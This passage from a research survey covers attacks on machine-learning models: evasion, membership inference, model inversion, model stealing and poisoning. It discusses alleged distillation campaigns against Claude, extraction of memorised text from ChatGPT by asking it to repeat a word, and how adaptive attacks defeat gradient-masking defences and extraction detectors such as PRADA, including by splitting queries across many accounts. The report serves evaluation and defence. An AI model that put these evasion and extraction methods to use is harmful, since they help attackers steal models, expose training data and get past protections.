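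Practitioners also differ in what they count as an attack. Bieringer and colleagues describe people who started a sentence talking about evasion and finished it talking about cryptographic keys. In the larger survey, six of the 24 incidents turned out to be data breaches, which may have had nothing to do with machine learning. Rates of reported "AI attacks" from surveys without a follow-up question are therefore close to meaningless.

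### Campaigns to copy language models

Model stealing ranked no higher than membership inference in the 2022 survey, but it accounts for the largest incidents on record. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their own models on answers from its model Claude. It said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and that one reseller's network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once.

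| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless rewordings of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produces training data for reasoning models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

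Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports Anthropic's count of over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. That is about nine times as many as in the three earlier campaigns together. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts.

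Other American organisations have made similar charges. On 8 September, US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of doing the same, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

China rejected the US claims the day after the agencies published them (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026). Alibaba had not answered the same newspaper's request for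 comment in June (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who attributed the charge to anxiety about losing technological dominance.

Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate method, but complains that the companies used false accounts to get around its terms of service and its ban on sales to China. The ministry called the complaint "groundless", though its argument that the technique is neutral does not address it.

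Outsiders can't easily check who is right. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from industry partners, but it has not published these data. It also has interests at stake, because it competes with the accused firms and supports US export controls, which it argues the campaigns justify. Several organisations have made similar accusations, which gives Anthropic's claims some support, though all of them are American and some share information with each other.

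Even if every figure is right, the number of exchanges measures effort and is only weak evidence of success. Anthropic published neither the accuracy of the resulting models nor their agreement with Claude. It says that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models, but does not estimate how much worse their models would have been otherwise. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

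Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because stolen image classifiers lose robustness, but Anthropic reports no test of it, and a company that distils a model can add its own safeguards.

### Training text from deployed models

Recovering training text verbatim from a language model is a form of data reconstruction. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers did this to ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word, such as "poem", forever. The model eventually produced other text, some of it memorised. They collected more than 10,000 memorised passages with about $200 worth of queries.

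Memorised text has also become evidence in court. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it submitted 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI objected that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get them. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society, over the lyrics of nine songs. The court held that storing the lyrics in a model's parameters was itself a form of copying.

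These cases show that deployed models reveal training text, but they are weak evidence of how often criminals exploit this. The people who recovered the text were researchers or owners of the works, who wanted to publicise their results. Someone who extracted private records would want to keep quiet. The owners also knew what to look for, so they could find memorised text much more easily than a stranger could.

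### Why the records are uneven

Some attacks leave more evidence than others. Copying a large language model takes millions of queries, which the company answering them can search for patterns. Anthropic noticed the same kinds of prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts. Membership inference may take only one query per record, which looks like normal use. If the attacker has downloaded the model, the developer cannot see the attack. The absence of reported cases of membership inference is therefore very weak evidence that nobody does it.

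Detection is imperfect even for model stealing. Random changes to the query images defeated the PRADA detector, and the resellers Anthropic describes mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to avoid detection. The campaigns that companies have reported may therefore be the ones that were poorly hidden.

Practitioners do not seem to know how likely they would be to notice an attack. Grosse and colleagues asked their 271 survey respondents to estimate this chance on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers spread evenly around 50, as if people were guessing, and the question was not useful for the analysis.

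Companies also choose which incidents to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. Its cases fall into seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and cyber operations. Only one area, distillation, corresponds to an attack family discussed here, model stealing, so the document can't be used to count attacks from the other families.

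In 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed adding attacks on machine learning to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques run by the non-profit MITRE. MITRE now has a separate catalogue for AI systems, ATLAS, with case studies arranged by technique. The number of cases under a technique does not show how common it is, because ATLAS includes researchers' exercises as well as real attacks and nobody has to report to it.

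The order of the families depends heavily on which of these measures one uses:

| Measure | Order of the attack families |
|---|---|
| Top threat for 28 organisations | Poisoning and backdoors, then inversion and membership inference together, then stealing, then evasion |
| Ratings by 139 practitioners | Poisoning first, the rest too close to separate |
| Systems open to outsiders | Membership inference, stealing and evasion level, with direct poisoning far behind |
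| Attacks that practitioners described | Evasion three, poisoning two, no others |
| Size of the campaigns disclosed in 2026 | Stealing |

Evasion ranks first only by number of described attacks, where it leads by one case, and two of its three cases may have been accidents. This supports the complaint that researchers do not focus on what concerns practitioners. It does not show that researchers should simply move to poisoning, because practitioners' fears are based on limited knowledge and the hardest family of attacks to detect is among those that rank low on incidents.

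## Audits of how defences are tested, and what official tests cover

Incident records are too incomplete to show whether a defence works, so developers have to rely on tests. Researchers on adversarial examples found over several years that faulty tests can make defences look stronger than they are. Many later tests of privacy defences had the same faults. In research on membership inference against language models, by contrast, faulty tests made the attacks look too strong.

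### How weak attacks made defences look strong

In 2018 the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted nine papers on defences that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks but had no formal proof. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined all nine in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that results from the defence's design. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

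Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The classifier behind the rounding step may be as fragile as ever. Write $g$ for the rounding step and $f$ for the classifier. Because $g(x)$ is close to $x$, an attacker can leave the rounding out when computing the gradient at an image $\hat x$:

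$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The attacker rounds the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and uses that gradient to change the unrounded image. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the search still finds adversarial examples.

Some other defences altered each image at random, so the gradient pointed in a different direction each time. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Others passed the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew enormous. For these, the attacker had to rewrite the search in terms of other variables.

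Of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, four fell to 0% accuracy under attack, two fell to 5% and 9%, and one kept 55%, on handwritten digits. The other two defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Adversarial training, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% on CIFAR-10, and a variant of it kept 15% under a smaller limit on how much the attack could change each image.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a failing attack:

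- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without the parameters does better than one with them.
- An attack that may change the image by any amount still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based search finds none.
- A larger bound does not make the attack more successful.

They cautioned that the list of five signs might not catch every case of obfuscated gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers nevertheless began to treat it as a sufficient test. A defence could show none of the five signs and still appear robust because of obfuscated gradients.

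Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. These tests were often still too weak. The table gives the team's results for two of the thirteen defences it broke, both on CIFAR-10 under the usual bound of 8/255.

| Defence | Inventors' result | Result with the new attack |
|---|---|---|
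| k-Winners-Take-All | 13.1% robust accuracy | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 50.0% robust accuracy | 0.16% |
| A detector that adds noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% |

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A minute change to the image can alter which signals survive, so the loss jumps about and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. The inventors had run gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step. Adding the defence to adversarial training turned out to make adversarial training worse.

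The detector adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the scores shift too much, because it assumes that adversarial examples are less stable than ordinary images. Standard attacks produce abnormally high confidence in the wrong label, which the detector flags. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its raw scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 10% to 17% of the altered images, depending on its settings. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of them, though it still rejects some ordinary images by mistake.

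All the techniques needed to test these defences already existed. Inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. This mistake is just as easy to make when testing a privacy defence, because it isn't specific to images.

### Privacy defences and the most exposed records

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, found three faults in tests of defences against membership inference. The tests used attacks that were weak or not adapted to the defence, averaged results over all records, and compared each new defence with a poor version of differentially private training.

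The complaint about averages also applies to the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which Carlini and colleagues had proposed as the better measure. A "defence" that reveals only whether Alice is in the training data would pass this test while giving her no privacy. With 50,000 records, an attacker's true-positive rate could exceed the false-positive rate by at most one in 50,000, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it would be no more than 0.102%.

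Real models also leak more about some training images than others. Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 models, each on a random half of the images, to calculate how reliably LiRA detects each image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 4% of members across the whole dataset, but it detected the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it. Highly exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

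Training 20,000 models for every defence is infeasible, so Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 "canaries", records chosen to be about as exposed as the most exposed real ones. They trained 64 models for each defence and put each canary in the training data of a random half of them. Each model was the target once, with the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, 16,000 of them about non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means 16 non-members wrongly identified as members.

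Images with random wrong labels make good canaries for an ordinary classifier, because the model can learn a random label only by memorising it. The 500 most exposed real images work less well, giving a true-positive rate of 63% instead of 99.9%, because only a few images are as exposed as the worst one.

The audit covered five defences, each with at least 88% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the share of canaries flagged at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

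| Defence | How it should protect members | Canaries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Randomises the confidence scores but keeps the order of the labels | Mislabelled images | About 30% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss from falling below a set level | Mislabelled images | Roughly 30% to 70% |
| SELENA | Trains the final model on answers from models that had not seen the record | Mislabelled images with a duplicate in the data | 52.7% |
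| DFKD | Trains the final model only on artificial images | Mislabelled images | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised learning | Learns most of its features without using labels | Unrelated photographs from ImageNet | Up to 65% |

DFKD seemed the most private of the five methods when scored over all records, but it was the second-least private for the canaries. Earlier papers had argued that such methods protect privacy because the artificial images don't look like the training images.

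Two of the defences needed a different attack. HAMP hides its confidence scores, and standard LiRA flagged only 2.1% of ordinary members. Aerni and colleagues therefore shifted and mirrored each image in 18 ways and recorded which versions the model still labelled correctly. This attack flagged almost three times as many members. For self-supervised learning, they attacked the part of the network that learns without labels. They reached the 65% with direct access to that part, so it overstates what someone who sees only the final answers could do.

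SELENA failed because its inventors' proof did not cover near-copies in the training data. They had shown that the first stage of the method leaks nothing about a record when the attacker queries only that record. But if the training data also contain a near-copy, a mislabelled record's label can reach the final model through the copy. In the audit, the copy was present only half the time, so a true-positive rate of about 50% was close to the maximum. The inventors had considered such pairs unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10.

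The papers that proposed the defences never compared them with a differentially private model above 80% accuracy, because their private models used enough noise for at least a moderate formal guarantee. Aerni and colleagues gave up the guarantee and tuned private training for accuracy. One version reached 88% accuracy with an epsilon above 3,000, and another reached 91% with an epsilon above 100 million. HAMP, the best of the five defences, exposed ten times as many canaries as the first version and was slightly less accurate. Defences about as accurate as the second version exposed at least 5.5 times as many canaries as that version did.

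This is good evidence that clipping and noise protect records in practice even when the formal guarantee is too weak to promise any protection. But it comes from one dataset, and Aerni and colleagues tested the private models only with standard LiRA, because nobody knew of a better attack on a finished private model. A future attack could narrow the difference. Private training also stopped giving reasonable protection when they raised the models' accuracy to about 92%.

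Jebreel and colleagues criticise the usual tests for the opposite reason, that they make the attacker too strong. Researchers often set the attack's threshold using the target model's own members and non-members, which an outsider would not have. When Jebreel and colleagues set it using only shadow models, the false-positive rate drifted from the intended level, and positive guesses often became much less reliable. Training methods that reduce overfitting weakened the LiRA attack further, as did starting from a model pretrained on public data.

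Both criticisms can be right, because Aerni and colleagues measure whether anyone's record is badly exposed, while Jebreel and colleagues measure how much a realistic outsider could trust a guess that a record was in the training data. The first measure matters to a hospital that promises privacy to every patient.

### Model inversion and model stealing

Smith and colleagues report that adaptive testing has not become standard for model inversion. Their simple changes to one attack showed that several defences were weak.

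PRADA, a detector for model stealing, examines each user's queries separately. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) confirms that it works in the laboratory against a single user, then describes an attack that spreads the queries evenly over 400 users. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attackers it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell to zero. Pooling all users' queries helped until the attacker mixed in meaningless traffic, after which fewer than 1% of the alarms were correct. Anthropic's report of campaigns that used thousands of false accounts suggests that testing with one user was never realistic.

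### Membership tests that measured the date

Membership inference attacks on language models looked stronger than they were. To test such an attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data and similar texts that were not. They seldom know exactly what a company trained on, so many used texts from before a model's release as likely members and texts from after it as non-members. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, reviewed this work and found at least ten new attacks that relied on such data.

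They trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by counting words, without using the language model. It did better than chance on all six datasets they tried. The table compares its AUC on four of those datasets with the AUC that the datasets' creators reported for their own membership attacks.

| Dataset | Word-count classifier | Reported attack | Telling words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia articles about events) | 99% | 74% | Years, such as 2014 and 2023 |
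| BookMIA (books under copyright) | 94% | 88% | "Didn't" in one group, "did not" in the other |
| Project Gutenberg (old books) | 99.7% | 86% | Standard text that the site adds to each book |
| Academic papers | 69% | 68% | Years in citations |

Someone who ignored the model and just looked for the word "2023" would have beaten the published attack on WikiMIA. The reported scores therefore cannot show whether the attacks detected any memorisation.

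The problem is hard to remove. Meeus had helped to create the last two datasets, and the old books in the groups were matched by original publication year. Meeus and colleagues also cut the first and last tenth of each book to remove the site's standard text, but the word-count classifier still had an AUC of 89%. Books that went online later had cleaner formatting and fewer racial slurs.

Removing non-members that overlap with the training data can create a new difference between members and non-members. Much online text exists in several copies, so a "non-member" may share whole passages with the training data. If researchers discard every non-member with substantial overlap, those that remain are unusual. Meeus and colleagues found that the word-count classifier reached an AUC of 86% on computer code and 78% on medical papers in a strictly filtered version of a public dataset. Without filtering,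 its AUC was close to 50% on both.

These attack papers and the early papers on adversarial defences made opposite errors for a similar reason. The researchers had not ruled out a mundane explanation for a result they liked. In the defence papers, the explanation was that the attack had got stuck, and in the attack papers, it was that the two groups of texts differed anyway. Reviewers may also check defences more strictly than attacks, as Zhang argues in explaining why attack papers outnumber defence papers.

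### What sound tests find

Meeus and colleagues tried nine attacks, five of them new, on a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than guessing on a lightly filtered random split of the data.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets a clean split between members and non-members from models that have already been trained. Developers shuffle the texts before training. If they also publish a copy of the model saved partway through its first pass over the data, the texts used before that point are members, the later texts are non-members, and the two groups differ only by chance. Wang and colleagues tested six attacks on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found AUCs from 48.7% to 51.3%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Classifiers given only the text did equally badly, as expected with a clean split.

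These six attacks take little compute because they don't need shadow models, so their failure could mean either that the models leak very little or that the attacks are weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models to run LiRA properly. After one pass over the training data, the usual practice, LiRA's AUC was 69.9% for a model with 85 million parameters and 55.3% for one with about a billion, though it did not fall steadily with size. Repetition raised the AUC from 62.0% to 74.4% when a small model saw half as much text twice.

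Language models therefore leak information about which examples they were trained on, and attacks that use little compute can miss this leak. But the strong attack found only a moderate leak under normal training conditions, and the largest of these models was tiny by current standards.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test. It used OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters whose training data are public, and matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A word-count classifier averaged an AUC of 50%. Two of the 18 attacks reached the highest average, 68%. One of these two is among the simplest attacks, and divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size. It did best on carefully selected mathematics problems and worst on the general text from the first stage of training,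 where its AUC was 59%.

The gap between 68% and the near-50% result from Wang and colleagues may have several causes. OLMo-Detect includes larger models and kinds of text that are easier to detect. Its non-members also went through a strict overlap filter, a kind of step that has caused problems before. The word-count check makes a large distortion unlikely, but it can't detect differences unrelated to word counts. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched members and non-members, AUCs moved by up to 42 points, so even a small flaw in the matching could matter. AUC also measures only average performance.

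Membership is easier to detect for a whole collection of texts. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the membership of a single text as close to undetectable, but a test on a dataset can combine many weak signals. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 51%, with independent, bell-shaped scores. The average scores of 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members would then differ by about 2.5 standard errors, enough to be fairly sure that the difference is real. An author with one article could learn almost nothing from such an attack, but a newspaper with a large archive might learn a lot. Combining the signals also adds up any small difference in style between members and non-members, so the newspaper would need unpublished articles of the same kind for comparison.

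### Which attacks the standards and the law name

Developers may consult official documents to decide what to test. The table compares NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks with Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. "Named" means the text uses the attack family's name or a common synonym. "General term" means the family fits under a broader phrase.

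| Family | NIST taxonomy | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Named | Named |
| Poisoning | Named | Named |
| Membership inference | Named | General term |
| Model inversion | Named, under data reconstruction | General term |
| Model stealing | Named, as model extraction | General term |

Article 15 uses the general term "confidentiality attacks", which plainly covers attacks that reveal training data. It is less clear whether the term also covers copying a model through queries that the owner allows. A recital in the Act's preamble mentions membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model, but recitals create no duties of their own. Jebreel and colleagues note that some standards bodies now classify membership inference as a threat to the confidentiality of training data.

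Article 15 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it does not apply to them yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

NIST's taxonomy defines attacks and discusses ways to reduce them, but it is voluntary guidance rather than a test. Article 15 calls for measures against the attacks "where appropriate", without specifying which attack to run, how strong it should be or what result is good enough. A developer could therefore address every family of attack in the table and still make all the mistakes described above.

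System cards, in which AI companies describe the tests they ran on a new model, need a stricter rule than the one used for the table. A card should count as covering a family of attacks only if it reports the result of trying one on the model itself. A jailbreak test would count towards evasion, but a statement that the company removed personal details from the training data would not count towards membership inference, because it describes a precaution and not a test. It also matters whether the testers adapted their attacks to the model's safeguards, since a low success rate for old jailbreaks is weak evidence of safety.

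### A test plan for one classifier

A hypothetical company uses a face-recognition model to open the doors of a sensitive site for 500 employees. It is considering adversarial training to stop people from getting in by wearing specially patterned glasses, and wants to know how this would affect its employees' privacy.

The company trains an ordinary model and a defended one on the same photographs, using the same network architecture. Suppose the ordinary model recognises 97% of new photographs and the defended one 94%. Accuracy affects leakage, so the company also needs an ordinary model at 94%, which it can get by saving a copy partway through training. But stopping early reduces membership leakage by itself, so the fully trained model should stay in the comparison. If the defended model leaks more than both ordinary models, its lower accuracy does not explain the difference.

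Each model then faces every family of attack:

| Family | Attack, adapted to the defence | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Projected gradient descent with many steps and restarts, and an attack that needs no gradient | Robust accuracy |
| Membership inference | LiRA, with shadow models that use the same defence, on both unaltered and altered photographs | Share of canaries flagged at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
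| Model inversion | A generator-based search with several loss functions and step sizes | Share of reconstructed faces that people match to the right employee |
| Model stealing | Copies trained with the same number of queries, using public faces and then photographs like the company's own | Agreement with the original, and the copy's robust accuracy when attacked directly |
| Poisoning | A hidden trigger in 0.1% and then 1% of the training photographs | Share of photographs with the trigger that open the door |

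The company could add 500 photographs under the wrong names as canaries. It should use them only to train test models, since a working model that had learned them might open the door to the wrong person. Before running any tests, the company should decide how much more leakage it would accept for a given gain in robustness. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose whichever measure favours the decision it has already made.

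The membership test follows the audit by Aerni and colleagues and uses 64 ordinary and 64 adversarially trained models. The evasion, inversion and stealing attacks can target some of these same models. Poisoning requires 12 new models, from three runs at each of two poisoning levels for both kinds of training. The total is 140 training runs, half of them adversarial. If an ordinary run takes an hour and an adversarial run eight, training takes 630 hours, or a little over three days on eight processors, plus the time for the attacks.

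### The cost of testing everything

Few developers have the resources for this kind of testing. Three days of computing is reasonable for a small classifier, but no company will train its largest language model 64 times to test its privacy. Hayes and colleagues needed thousands of training runs to study models of up to a billion parameters. Few people can design a good adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that this work cannot be automated.

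However, testers can choose attacks to suit the threat model. Membership inference reveals nothing new if a company trains only on public data whose contents it has already disclosed, and nobody needs to steal parameters that the company has published. If the face-recognition model runs on a guarded server and returns only "open" or "closed", the company can replace the white-box attacks with attacks that use only labels. It still needs the white-box attacks if the model runs on a wall-mounted device that a thief could remove to read the parameters.

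Some of the most useful steps take little effort if developers do them before training. They can remove duplicates from the whole collection of texts and then set aside a random part of it as a clean set of non-members. They can also insert unique random passages, called canaries, and check after training whether the model has memorised them. Neither step requires a second training run, but the results are less precise than those from many shadow models.

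Choosing tests by threat model works only if the threat model is right. Practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues could describe only the access they knew about. Access can also change, as when a company releases a model it used to keep on its own servers. Wang and Luan argue against analysing threats in isolation because one attack can supply what another needs. If an outsider can copy the door model, adversarial examples made on the copy may also open the door. A company should therefore try to steal its own model before it drops white-box tests on the grounds that its parameters are secret.
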